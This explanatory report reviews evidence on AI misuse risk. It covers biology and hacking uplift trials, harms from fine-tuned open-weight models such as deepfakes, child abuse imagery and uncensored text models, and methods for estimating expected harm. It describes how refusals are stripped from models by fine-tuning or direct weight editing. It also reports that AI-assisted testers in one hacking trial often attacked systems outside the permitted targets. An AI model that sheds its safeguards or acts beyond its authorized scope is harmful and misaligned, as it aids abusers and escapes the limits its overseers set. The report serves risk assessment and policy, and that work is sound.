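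Trials often express uplift as a ratio. If p₁ is the share of people who succeed with the model and p₀ the share who succeed without it, then

risk ratio = p₁ / p₀

odds ratio = [p₁ / (1 − p₁)] / [p₀ / (1 − p₀)]

A rise from 50% to 75% is a risk ratio of 1.5 but an odds ratio of 3, so the same result can sound much larger when reported as an odds ratio.

Few researchers have run uplift trials on harmful abilities, a shortage that *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) calls "concerning". Yet companies and governments increasingly cite these trials in decisions about releasing models, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026).

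### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest trial in a real laboratory, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people around Boston who had very little laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. In the summer of 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

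Researchers randomly assigned 77 of the 153 participants to a group that could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. These models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. The other 76 participants could use the internet, but AI tools were blocked.

Five tasks imitated the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence: measuring out small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included useless ones. The primary outcome was completing the three core tasks (cells, DNA and virus). The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

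The table gives 95% intervals calculated from the counts.

| Result | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77: 5.2% (2.0% to 12.6%) | 5 of 76: 6.6% (2.8% to 14.5%) |
| Completed the cell task | 53 of 77: 68.8% (57.8% to 78.1%) | 42 of 76: 55.3% (44.1% to 65.9%) |

The group with models did slightly worse on the primary outcome, but the difference was not statistically significant (risk ratio 0.79, 95% interval 0.24 to 2.62).

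Other results suggested that the models may have helped. The group with models had higher success rates in four of the five tasks and finished the cell task about six days sooner. The difference in the cell task was not quite statistically significant (P = 0.059). It became significant when Hong and colleagues counted only the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, but dropping people after random assignment can make the groups less alike.

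The researchers also broke the later tasks into 22 steps, and the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. These results are far from independent, because anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones. Pooling all five tasks in a statistical model gave an estimated improvement of 1.42 times on a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues built the statistical model after seeing how few people had finished, so its estimate is something for later work to test and doesn't overturn the main result.

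### What nine completions can rule out

Only nine people completed the core tasks. The researchers had chosen the number of participants by assuming success rates of 18.8% for the internet group, which had no models, and 40.4% for the group with models. They also surveyed specialists and experienced forecasters, who expected 12% and 27%. Both sets of predictions were too high for the internet group and much too high for the group with models.

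A real effect is easy to miss when so few people succeed. With five completions in the internet group, the other group needed 13 to show a significant benefit by the trial's own statistical test, so even twice as many completions would not have been enough.

A trial's statistical power is the chance that it will detect an effect of a given size. Hong and colleagues calculated that their trial had 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%. If a model had doubled novices' odds, the trial would therefore have failed to detect the effect about two times in three. The trial had 73% power to detect a tripling of the odds.

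The trial gives evidence against a very large effect. The 40% success rate in the original plan lies far above the interval for the group with models, and a risk ratio above about 2.6 is unlikely. The trial suggests that mid-2025 models had not turned most novices into competent virologists, but it doesn't show that AI is useless in the laboratory.

### Novices at a computer

In the same month, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, reported large gains on biology tasks that people can do entirely at a computer. They studied two sets of novices on eight benchmarks:

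- Ten people from mostly non-technical backgrounds, such as English and film, answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months. They alternated between having models and having only the internet.
- Another 47 people with technical backgrounds and some programming experience took on longer coding tasks, usually one each. The researchers assigned them to one condition at random.

The longest task allowed 13 hours. The models included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, halfway through, Claude Opus 4.

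Overall accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but this is an odds ratio. Dividing one accuracy by the other gives about 3.4. The results varied a lot between tests:

| Test | Internet only | With models | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
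| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |
| Designing DNA fragments | 16.7% | 77.8% | – |
| Long-form virology task | 58.2% | 53.4% | – |

Novices with models beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. But the comparison favors the novices, because experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while novices had up to 90 minutes on the two tests in the table.

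The design has other weaknesses. The ten non-technical participants switched conditions in a fixed order rather than a random one, and so few people did most of the questions that their individual habits could have affected the result. Only about 15 people attempted the fragment task. But people with models did better on seven of the eight benchmarks, often by a wide margin, and none of these flaws seems big enough to explain the difference.

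On most tests, the best model alone outscored novices using models. On a test of molecular biology, the best model scored 49% and the novices with models scored 25%. The novices apparently got less from the models than they could have by asking poor questions or rejecting good answers.

### Why the two studies disagree

Different models can't be the main reason the two studies' results differ, since both gave people o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4. The laboratory participants had at least as much time as those in the other study, at 156 hours each, although experiments that fail after several days use that up quickly. Motivation is also a weak explanation, because both studies paid volunteers who had no wish to cause harm.

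Physical skill is the most obvious possible explanation. Both laboratory groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which makes sense if people learn to handle cells by watching someone do it. Based on the two studies, the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work.

That can't be the whole explanation, because the models seemed to help most with growing cells, which takes manual skill. The group with models did worse than the internet group at finishing the DNA assembly, where the models often made planning mistakes, giving wrong sequences and recommending the wrong materials.

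In the computer study, people with models did extremely well at designing DNA fragments, a related desk task. They could program, so they may have had the model write code to check its designs, while a laboratory novice who asked a chatbot for a sequence had no easy way to spot an error. If so, the users' programming skill explains part of the difference between the studies.

The tasks also differed in how much a correct answer from the model helped. A novice can get full marks on a multiple-choice question by copying that answer. In the laboratory, a novice with the same answer still has several days' work to do, and the primary outcome required success at three tasks in a row. The computer study therefore measured something close to the models' own benchmark scores, minus any points people lost when using the models.

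Access to sources may also matter. In the one test without a gain, the long-form virology task, both groups received the key scientific paper at the start. Zhang and colleagues think this removed much of the advantage of having a model. If they are right, some of the uplift in the other tests came from help finding the right source, which a patient attacker could eventually find without AI. The evidence is weak because the researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions for that task.

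### Later trials of attack planning

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, July 2026) reports a single Amazon experiment that shows the gap between a model giving good answers and people getting better results. In the experiment, 527 non-experts wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, with or without an unreleased model. Some wrote a plan without the model and revised it with the model the next day. Experts scored the plans without knowing who had used AI.

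The reviewers judged that the model gave expert-level instruction in 69% of the chemical plans and 19% of the biological ones, but only the radiological plans met the study's definition of material uplift. To meet it, a measure of plan quality had to improve significantly, by at least a tenth of its scale, both when people wrote a plan with the model and when they used it to revise one. The chemical plans improved in some operational respects on revision, but that didn't meet the definition.

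Amazon added training and filters to reduce the radiological uplift, and Gupta and colleagues report that the model then stayed below the thresholds. These safeguards suit a closed model better than an open-weight one.

Reflection AI ran a much smaller trial before releasing Beam. Twenty people without scientific education had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, both open-weight models. Nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi users scored zero. The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi, and most of that difference came from one Kimi user who scored 56.

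Both models had scored more than 50% on a virology test on which experts averaged 21%, so the trial is another case of high-scoring models doing little for most novices. But Reflection AI went too far in concluding that neither model offers material uplift to novices. Every group had a model, so the trial could compare Beam with Kimi but not with the internet. Refusals may also explain some of the zeros, since Beam refused 63% of requests related to catastrophic biological harm in a separate test.

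### A trial with experienced hackers

The result was much clearer in cybersecurity. *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied 40 people with experience of penetration testing (authorized attempts to break into a system), who spent eight hours attacking identical copies of a simulated company network. The researchers paired them by experience and gave one randomly chosen person in each pair an AI agent running the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

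| Result | With the model | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Average score for flaws found | 66 | 27 |
| Reached the internal network | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Attacked systems outside the permitted targets | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

The person with the model scored higher in 18 of the 20 pairs. The highest individual score, 158, went to someone working without AI, so the model raised the typical result more than the best one. Using the model cost roughly $7.50 per participant, about 5% of what they earned.

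Working alone on the same network, the agent scored 76, more than the average for people with the model, but never got past the outer network. Some people using the model did, often by telling the agent to abandon a dead end and try another target. Few people got that far without the model. In biology, novices had mostly held the models back, but here people helped the model get further than it did alone, which a benchmark score for the agent would not have shown.

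Yu and colleagues tested one model in one network, with participants who already knew how to hack. The comparison group had no AI, so the trial shows how much AI helped in total rather than how much more DeepSeek's model helped than older open models would have. Still, it is direct evidence that a freely downloadable model can make skilled people much better at breaking into a network.

### No trial of a tampered model

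No published trial appears to have given people a maliciously fine-tuned open-weight model. Hong and colleagues switched off the external classifiers on closed models, but that doesn't remove any refusals the models themselves learned.

The safety gap's effect on what people can do has therefore not been measured. Removing refusals might make little difference on harmless stand-in tasks, which models mostly answer anyway. In the computer study, 90% of the participants with models showed no sign of trouble with safeguards. But removing refusals could make a large difference to someone who openly asks for help with a weapon and would otherwise get none.

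Tampering could also reduce uplift. Crude fine-tuning makes some models less accurate, and a novice would struggle to notice the errors. Extra training in a dangerous field might provide more uplift, but so far researchers have measured its effect only on test scores.

Yu and colleagues did not need to tamper with the model in their cybersecurity trial. They chose DeepSeek's model partly because it would do authorized hacking without frequent safety interruptions. When an open model rarely refuses, testing the released version is close to testing what an attacker would use, apart from any skill that further training could add.

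### Do benchmarks exaggerate, or do trials understate?

The evidence that benchmarks exaggerate the danger comes mainly from biology. By mid-2025, models were beating experts on written tests, but in a trial, access to models did not noticeably help novices complete the core laboratory work. Hong and colleagues point out that specialists write the test questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask and may not recognize a wrong answer. The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways, because it supplied a working laboratory and all the materials, and participants never had to combine the separate tasks into one project.

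The first argument for the opposite view is that both February studies tested older models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of worst-case risk. All 13 open models that Reflection AI tested in 2026 scored at least 48% on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test. The models in the 2025 computer study averaged 41%, though on a different selection of questions. Anyone can now download a model that probably knows more about the subject than the models in either February study.

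The laboratory participants were also inexperienced users. They had four hours of training in how to use AI, and 40% of those with models never uploaded a photograph of their work. Participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells, so the trial provides little evidence that more practice would have helped.

Automation could matter more than practice, because a novice with a laboratory robot would need less of the manual skill that laboratory work usually demands. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) treats that skill as one of the main barriers for novices. In *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026), AI agents beat the median expert at three computer-based tasks, including writing instructions for a laboratory robot. When the researchers ran one model's scripts on a real robot, it assembled DNA correctly.

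The case that high scores exaggerate how much a model helps people cause harm is stronger for laboratory work, at least with the models tested so far. It is weak for work on a computer, because the model can produce the finished result or, as in the hacking trial, take most of the actions itself. A modest benchmark score can even understate how much a skilled person will achieve with the model in computer work.

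In the Beam trial, one Kimi user scored 56 while eight of the other nine scored zero. The high score may have been a fluke of marking, or the person may have been unusually good at getting help from a model, and a trial of 20 people is too small to show which. If one novice in ten really could score that high, the median score of zero would understate the risk.

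## What harm from fine-tuned open models has been observed?

Uplift trials have to stop before anyone gets hurt, so evidence of actual harm comes from hotlines, victims, security agencies and the websites where people trade models and images. The evidence is strongest for sexual images made without the subject's consent, because making and sharing such an image is itself a harm. A tampered text model leads to harm less directly, since someone still has to use its answers to commit a crime.

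### Sexual images of real people

People usually fine-tune an image model on photographs of a particular person to make it depict that person reliably. The result is typically a low-rank adapter, a file small enough to share easily. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) counted such models on Civitai, a popular site for sharing image models. By the end of 2024, users had uploaded 34,439 models with the tag "Celebrity", and 80% of them were adapters. Together they had about 14.9 million downloads. The tag is used loosely, since at least one target had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

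The researchers also labeled by hand a separate set of models, all based on Stable Diffusion or Flux, two families of open image models. Of the roughly 2,080 meant to depict identifiable people, 96% depicted women.

It is harder to say how many of these models people used for sexual images. For ethical reasons, Hawkins and colleagues didn't generate any images, so they had to judge each model's purpose from its name, tags and description. Only 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models had the tag "sexy", and far fewer had a more explicit one. The tags probably understate sexual use, because Civitai prohibits sexual depictions of real people, which gives uploaders a reason not to advertise them. But some people must have downloaded the models to make harmless pictures. Hawkins and colleagues conclude that they can't tell from the platforms' data how many intimate images people made, since one download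 might lead to thousands of images or none.

Download counts are also a rough measure of use. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) studied five years of downloads from Hugging Face. They counted at most one download per user per day, but software that automatically kept fetching older models without using them still inflated those models' totals. Civitai's figures may be inflated in a similar way. Download counts can understate use too, because they miss copies that people pass to each other.

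A better approach is to count the images. In *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) collected 41 days of posts from a 4chan board where users ask each other for sexual images of particular people. They found 15,902 AI-made sexual images and 8,203 videos, and about 56% of them showed people who weren't celebrities. Several items may show the same person, but nearly every item is an act of abuse that has already happened.

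To find out which models people had used, the researchers ran the material through a commercial detector that ranks the likely sources. For each video, they tested five frames and took the most common answer. The detector attributed 42.4% of the fully synthetic images to the Stable Diffusion family and 15.3% to Flux. It attributed 66.5% of the videos to Wan and 7.3% to Hunyuan. All four are open-weight families, and together they account for about 13,900 items, or 58% of the total. The remainder includes 2,363 photographs in which someone had used AI to remove a person's clothing, and the detector can't reliably trace these.

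The percentages make these attributions look more certain than they are. The evidence Cui and colleagues cite for the detector is about how well it tells AI images from real ones, which is easier than identifying the model that made an image. The detector also identifies only a family of models, not a particular fine-tuned copy.

However, there is indirect evidence of fine-tuning. The detector attributed 36.4% of the celebrity images to SDXL, a member of the Stable Diffusion family, but only 18.2% of the others. This difference fits the supply of adapters. Of the 1,451 openly sexual models that board users had posted or pointed to, 864 were adapters for a specific person, nearly always a famous woman. For victims who aren't famous, newer tools can work from a single photograph, without an adapter trained on that person. The underlying model may still have needed fine-tuning to produce sexual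 material at all. Wan's developers, for example, say they filtered inappropriate content out of its training data, but fine-tuning can restore the model's ability to produce it.

Cui and colleagues see a shift from celebrities toward ordinary people, who made up only 4.7% of targets in earlier research. Easier tools probably contributed, but an unknown part of the change comes from looking at a different website. The main marketplace in the earlier research allowed only celebrities as targets, while the 4chan board has no such rule.

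The study also shows that harmful adapters are hard to withdraw. Almost all of the sexual models came through one public archive. Hugging Face or Civitai had once hosted nearly everything in it, and 63% of the models had disappeared from their original site at least once but were still available to download.

### Child sexual abuse images

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British charity that finds child sexual abuse images online and works to have them removed. According to IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026), its analysts confirmed 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos of child sexual abuse in 2025. Of these, 3,443 were videos, up from 13 in 2024.

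IWF has since announced that it found more AI-generated images in the first half of 2026 (6,310) than in all of 2025 (4,512), according to Pandey (2026), *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*. The monthly rate was therefore about 2.8 times as high. (An earlier IWF page, *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*, gives the 2025 total as 4,586, which hardly changes the result.) AI-generated images were still only about 1% of the 449,298 criminal images that IWF recorded in 2025.

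Children are also reporting more suspected fake sexual images of themselves. A British service that helps under-18s get sexual images of themselves taken down received 420 reports of suspected fakes in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025. Some of those images may come from ordinary photo editing, according to CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*.

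The IWF's count, unlike a count of downloads, includes only images that a trained analyst has judged to be criminal. But it depends on where analysts look and what the public reports, so it can rise because there are more images or because people find a larger share of them. It also misses images that offenders keep on their own computers or exchange over encrypted networks. The IWF expects that many more models have been fine-tuned to make such images than its monitoring can show.

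Analysts have several ways to connect such images to open models. Some image files record the model, software and adapters used to make them, although offenders can delete this record. Offenders also discuss their methods and share models openly on dark-web forums. In December 2025, analysts found 202 custom models on a single forum, including some trained to reproduce identified victims. Analysts also recognize many victims from earlier cases, so they can tell when a new image shows something that never happened. If an adapter trained on the same child is circulating, the image was probably made with a fine-tuned model, though this is not proof for any single image.

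IWF concludes that open models "remain the tool of choice" for offenders who generate this material. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* also describes modified open-weight image models as the most common tools. One reason is that a company running a hosted service, such as xAI's Grok Imagine, might be able to identify the user. Some forums therefore warn members against hosted services or ban people who try to use them.

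That evidence comes largely from people who discuss their methods on forums. It leaves out people who typed a request into a hosted app, and there may be many of them. Cui and colleagues cite an estimate that Grok users generated 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, including 23,000 of children. The estimate isn't comparable with the IWF's count, since a sexualized image may not meet the legal definition of abuse material. Still, it suggests that a hosted model with weak safeguards can produce abusive images on a very large scale without anyone changing its weights.

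Some of the harm to children comes directly from fine-tuning. Offenders have trained adapters on images of a woman whom the IWF calls Olivia, who was abused between the ages of three and eight and is now in her twenties. They share these adapters for free, so anyone who downloads one can make new images of her. The IWF also found subscription sites that let customers with no technical skill generate images using ready-made fine-tuned models, some clearly based on known victims.

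### Three counts of uncensored text models

For text models, researchers have mostly counted uncensored models rather than instances of harm. The largest recent count is 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), which searched Hugging Face for models published between January 2024 and early March 2026. It found 3,471 original uncensored models and 8,164 compressed copies, which run more easily on ordinary computers.

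A year earlier, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) counted 11,598 uncensored models on the same site. Sokhansanj profiled 8,608 in another 2025 study, which 10a Labs summarizes.

| Survey | Number | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 10a Labs, originals | 3,471 | Models whose makers intentionally removed refusals |
| 10a Labs, with copies | 11,635 | The same models plus compressed copies |
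| Lin and colleagues | 11,598 | Models without proper safeguards, including copies, merged models and some base models as released |
| Sokhansanj | 8,608 | Uncensored models found on Hugging Face by 2025 |

The two totals above 11,000 are within 37 of each other by coincidence. According to 10a Labs, about 89 uncensored models appeared each month before November 2025, so its method would have found only about 1,800 originals by August 2025, when Lin and colleagues published. Lin and colleagues reached a similar total from a smaller pool because they used a wider definition and also counted models from before 2024. Sokhansanj's figure falls between 10a Labs' two totals, as expected, because that count was earlier and included at least some copies.

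Lin and colleagues' definition covers any model that can produce harmful content because it lacks proper safeguards, whether or not anyone removed them. Their study reports more than 19 million downloads of Mistral-7B-v0.1, a base model that its developer released without moderation. Those downloads therefore don't measure demand for tampered models.

The two teams also found their models differently. Lin and colleagues started with 1,218 models they had already labeled, then traced which other models descended from them. A model trained from an uncensored parent or on a harmful dataset was probably uncensored. They checked a random sample of 84 of the models they had found, and all 84 were uncensored, so the true error rate is probably below 3.5%. The check doesn't show how many uncensored models the method missed.

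10a Labs searched by keyword and had an AI model, GPT-5, sort 17,727 candidates in a single pass. About 30% were irrelevant. Nobody compared GPT-5's labels with human judgments, so the survey's error rate is unknown.

None of the surveys counts only fine-tuned models. 10a Labs included models whose refusals people had removed by editing the weights directly, a method that now accounts for much of the growth. A tool released in late 2025 let people do this with a single command. In the following months, the number of new originals rose from about 89 a month to about 338, and by early 2026, 54% of them were made with the tool. An estimate of harm from fine-tuning alone should exclude models made by direct editing, though they belong in an estimate of harm from tampering.

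Models labeled uncensored don't always obey. Those in Sokhansanj's study complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests.

### From published models to crime

To get closer to actual use, 10a Labs searched the code-sharing site GitHub and found 1,643 applications that ran on or recommended an uncensored model. It classed 411 of them, or 25%, as explicitly malicious, meaning that their makers designed them for hacking, fraud, writing malware or producing other content that depends on the lack of safeguards. The rest could serve good or bad purposes. General-purpose chatbots were the largest group, at 37% of all the applications.

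The 25% figure is sensitive to mistakes by the classifier. Let π be the true share of malicious applications, and suppose the classifier mislabels a fraction e of each kind. The share it reports is then

(1 − e)π + e(1 − π)

If the error rate e is 10%, a reported share of 25% corresponds to a true share of about 19%, or 308 applications. If e is 20%, the true share is about 8%, or 137 applications. The share falls quickly because most applications aren't malicious, so even a modest error rate mislabels many ambiguous ones as malicious. These error rates are hypothetical, but nobody can rule them out without human checks.

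The number of applications also doesn't measure how many people use them, since a malicious repository may be a student's abandoned project or a tool with thousands of customers. The 1,643 applications had about 11,600 GitHub stars in total, which users give to bookmark a project, or seven each on average. That suggests most of them have small audiences, though criminals have little reason to bookmark a project publicly.

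The number of new models is an even poorer indicator of use. New applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. Growth sped up in mid-2025, months before the surge in uncensored models, and 10a Labs links this to software that made such models easier to install. There were already more uncensored models than developers were using, so another thousand on Hugging Face may add very little harm.

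Evidence from criminal forums is more direct but much scarcer. Lin and colleagues found 32 listings related to uncensored models on three underground forums. The main uses were erotic role-play, writing malicious code and help with hacking. Experienced members also showed newcomers how to build cheap alternatives to the chatbots that criminals sell to each other. The listings show that people with criminal aims want these models, but they don't show how many attacks followed or whether any succeeded.

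Criminals often do no fine-tuning themselves. In one case that 10a Labs describes, a GitHub user built two hacking tools on an uncensored model that someone else had published. The user made the tools malicious through the instructions and software around the model, without changing the weights any further. This is what we would expect if a few skilled people tamper with models and many others use the modified models.

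On November 24, 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. The agency said that AI had made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel, and that good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen.

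It is unclear whether those attackers had fine-tuned the open models, used a ready-made uncensored copy or run the original release. Many of them probably didn't need to change anything, since some open-weight models, such as GLM-5.2, hardly ever refuse hacking tasks. Anyone who did fine-tune a model to make it more capable would have strong reason to keep it private. The agency's statement is therefore good evidence that open-weight models contribute to real attacks, but it is little help in judging the role of fine-tuning.

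### Would the harm have happened anyway?

To attribute an incident to a fine-tuned model, an investigator has to establish that the offender used AI, identify the model, show that someone had modified it, and show that the modification made a difference. Most investigations don't need to establish all of this, because the offence is usually the same whatever software the offender used.

The IWF reports that in Spain in 2023, 20 girls aged 11 to 17 came forward as victims of apps that turn ordinary photographs into nude ones, and that investigators identified 11 boys who had made or passed on the images. Identifying the people involved doesn't establish whether a fine-tuned model was used, because the makers of such apps needn't disclose which model they run or whether anyone fine-tuned it.

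Hawkins and colleagues cite surveys in which 15% of American high school students had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone connected with their school, and 13% of British teenagers had experience of a sexual deepfake. These surveys come closer to measuring the total harm than any count of models does, but they don't distinguish between open and closed tools. Software that identifies which model another was fine-tuned from could help when police seize the weights, but investigators often have only the output.

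Some of the harm linked to a fine-tuned model might have happened without fine-tuning, even when the link is confirmed. Suppose investigators trace 1,000 abusive images to adapters. If the people who made them would otherwise have produced 600 similar images with a hosted service or a photo editor, fine-tuning caused 400 additional images. Researchers can't observe that baseline of 600, so they have to judge how readily offenders would have switched to other tools.

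Offenders who generate child abuse images and avoid hosted services would have trouble replacing an adapter. Hosted services are the easiest alternative, but these offenders fear surveillance, and no general-purpose model has learned what a particular victim looks like. Fine-tuning probably accounts for a large share of the images they generate. Its share is likely smaller for sexual images of adults, since the Grok estimate suggests that many people will use a hosted model if it can produce such images.

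Hawkins and colleagues found that uploads to Civitai of models for generating images of celebrities jumped in August 2024, the month Flux came out, and reached almost 2,400 in December. Flux was a better open model and cheap to adapt, and its release seems to have increased the supply of deepfake models. But Civitai was also growing, which may explain part of the rise, and upload counts don't measure how many images people made.

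Fine-tuning could contribute little to cyberattacks even if open weights contribute a lot. An attacker without uncensored models could still use an open-weight model that rarely refuses as originally released, or buy resold access to a closed model. Fine-tuning could matter more if developers trained open-weight models to refuse more hacking requests or removed more of their hacking skill, because attackers would then gain more from tampering.

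None of these records concerns biological or chemical weapons, which account for much of the worry about open-weight models. A few years without such an attack would be only weak evidence that the risk is low. If fine-tuned models caused one such attack every ten years on average, there would still be about a 74% chance of none in the first three years.

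## Can the evidence be turned into an estimate of expected harm, and why is the range so wide?

Model counts, test scores and trial results each describe one part of the path to harm, and none of them is in dollars or deaths. The usual way to combine them is to multiply three quantities:

added harm per year = attempts × rise in the chance of success × damage per success

Suppose 20 groups a year attempt a certain fraud, a fine-tuned model raises each group's chance of success from 10% to 15%, and each success costs the victims $2 million. The expected added harm is 20 × 0.05 × $2 million, or $2 million a year. "Expected" here means the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each one is.

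In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) use nearly the same three factors for catastrophic terrorism. They think AI help with planning will probably raise the number of attempts and the success rate. They are less sure that it will make attacks more severe, because carrying one out still involves physical obstacles.

The short formula holds the number of attempts and the damage fixed. If a model also attracts new attackers or lets them reach bigger targets, the analyst has to compare two complete worlds, one with the model (1) and one without it (0):

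added harm = N₁p₁D₁ − N₀p₀D₀

Here N is the number of attempts, p is the chance of success, and D is the damage. If the model in the fraud example also increased the number of groups from 20 to 30, the added harm would be $9 million − $4 million = $5 million, two and a half times the first estimate.

### How three uncertain inputs combine

In practice nobody knows the inputs this well. In an invented example, an analyst gives each input a 90% range, meaning a 90% probability that the true value lies inside it. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten.

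| Input | Low end | High end | Width in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 1 | 100 | 2.0 |
| Rise in the chance of success | 0.1 percentage points | 5 percentage points | 1.7 |
| Damage per success | $1 million | $1 billion | 3.0 |

Multiplying the three low ends gives $1,000 a year, and multiplying the three high ends gives $5 billion. These extremes exaggerate the uncertainty, since all three inputs would have to be near the same end at once. Suppose instead that the errors are independent and each input is lognormal, which means that its logarithm follows a bell curve. The widths then combine like this:

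√(2.0² + 1.7² + 3.0²) ≈ 4.0

The 90% range for the added harm covers about four orders of magnitude, from roughly $23,000 to $220 million a year, with a median of $2.2 million.

The same calculation shows how much better information would narrow the range. If a perfect trial measured the rise in the chance of success exactly, the range would still cover √(2.0² + 3.0²) ≈ 3.6 orders of magnitude. Knowing the damage exactly instead would reduce the range to about 2.6. The widths are squared before they are added, so the widest input affects the range most.

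Expected harm is the mean, which is far above the median in such a lopsided distribution. In this example, the mean is about $110 million a year, 49 times the median and higher than 92% of the possible values. About 87% of it comes from the worst 5% of possibilities, which lie outside the 90% range. Two analysts who agreed on every input could therefore report $2.2 million or $110 million a year, depending on whether they gave the median or the mean.

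Assuming that the three inputs are independent probably makes the range too narrow. A more capable model might attract more attackers, help each one more and let them hit larger targets. If the three inputs were perfectly correlated, the 90% range would run from $1,000 to $5 billion.

### SaferAI's models of cybercrime

SaferAI has published the most detailed attempt to fill in the formula with real estimates. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* covers nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states, and splits the number of attempts into two factors:

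annual loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

An attack has several steps, such as getting into a network and then moving through it, and the researchers assume that it fails if any step fails. Its chance of success is therefore also a product, found by multiplying the chances of success at each step. If six steps each work 80% of the time, the whole attack works 26% of the time. Raising each step to 85% raises the total to 38%. Small errors in estimating each step's chance of success compound in the same way.

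To connect the factors to AI, the researchers picked hacking tasks of increasing difficulty from two benchmarks. For one scenario, ransomware attacks on small firms, they asked nine cybersecurity experts what each factor would be if attackers had a model that could solve a given task. The experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence in that range. They then discussed their reasons and estimated again. Each round required 50 estimates per person, which may be why only nine of the 43 experts invited agreed to take part.

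For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play the roles of five different experts. They then drew thousands of random combinations of values from all these ranges to produce a distribution of annual losses.

The AI of October 2025 increased expected losses in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in amateur phishing. No single factor accounted for the uncertainty in the total. The experts disagreed much more about the number of attackers and the damage than about the chances of success, and their disagreement grew as the hypothetical model became more capable. Two people's estimates of a probability can differ by at most 100 percentage points, but there is no similar limit on how much their estimates of the number of criminals who will take up a new tool can differ.

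Both groups assessed the ransomware scenario. The AI estimators' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates for the other factors were up to 70% lower. The human experts' estimates implied a much larger increase in total losses, sometimes more than ten times as large. The mean of the human experts' distribution was also above its middle half, as in the invented example.

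In two scenarios, espionage by states and ransomware attacks on large firms, expected losses fell when attackers got AI. The researchers give two reasons. The AI-generated estimates reflected the possibility that the tools of 2025 might hinder skilled attackers. They also had narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the estimates they started from, and cutting off the upper tail lowers the mean even if attacks are no harder. Part of the apparent fall in losses may therefore come from overconfident estimates.

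The results don't separate open-weight releases from other AI, because the attackers in the study may use either a modified open-weight model or a closed model with its safeguards bypassed. SaferAI's researchers also advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage.

### Forecasts of biological risk

There is no record of AI-assisted biological attacks from which to estimate a baseline, so researchers have surveyed forecasters. The largest such survey when it appeared was *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), which the Forecasting Research Institute summarizes in *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The 68 participants were 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. They estimated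 the probability of a human-caused epidemic in 2028, accidental or deliberate, that killed more than 100,000 people.

The median expert put the annual probability at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI had matched a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments. If the epidemic killed 100,000 people, the minimum toll, the difference of 1.2 percentage points would come to 1,200 expected deaths a year. If it killed 10 million, the difference would come to 120,000. So people who agree on the probability can still reach estimates that differ a hundredfold, depending on how many deaths they assume.

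A conditional forecast also doesn't isolate what the AI causes. A world in which AI passes that test early probably differs in other ways, and a forecaster will take those differences into account.

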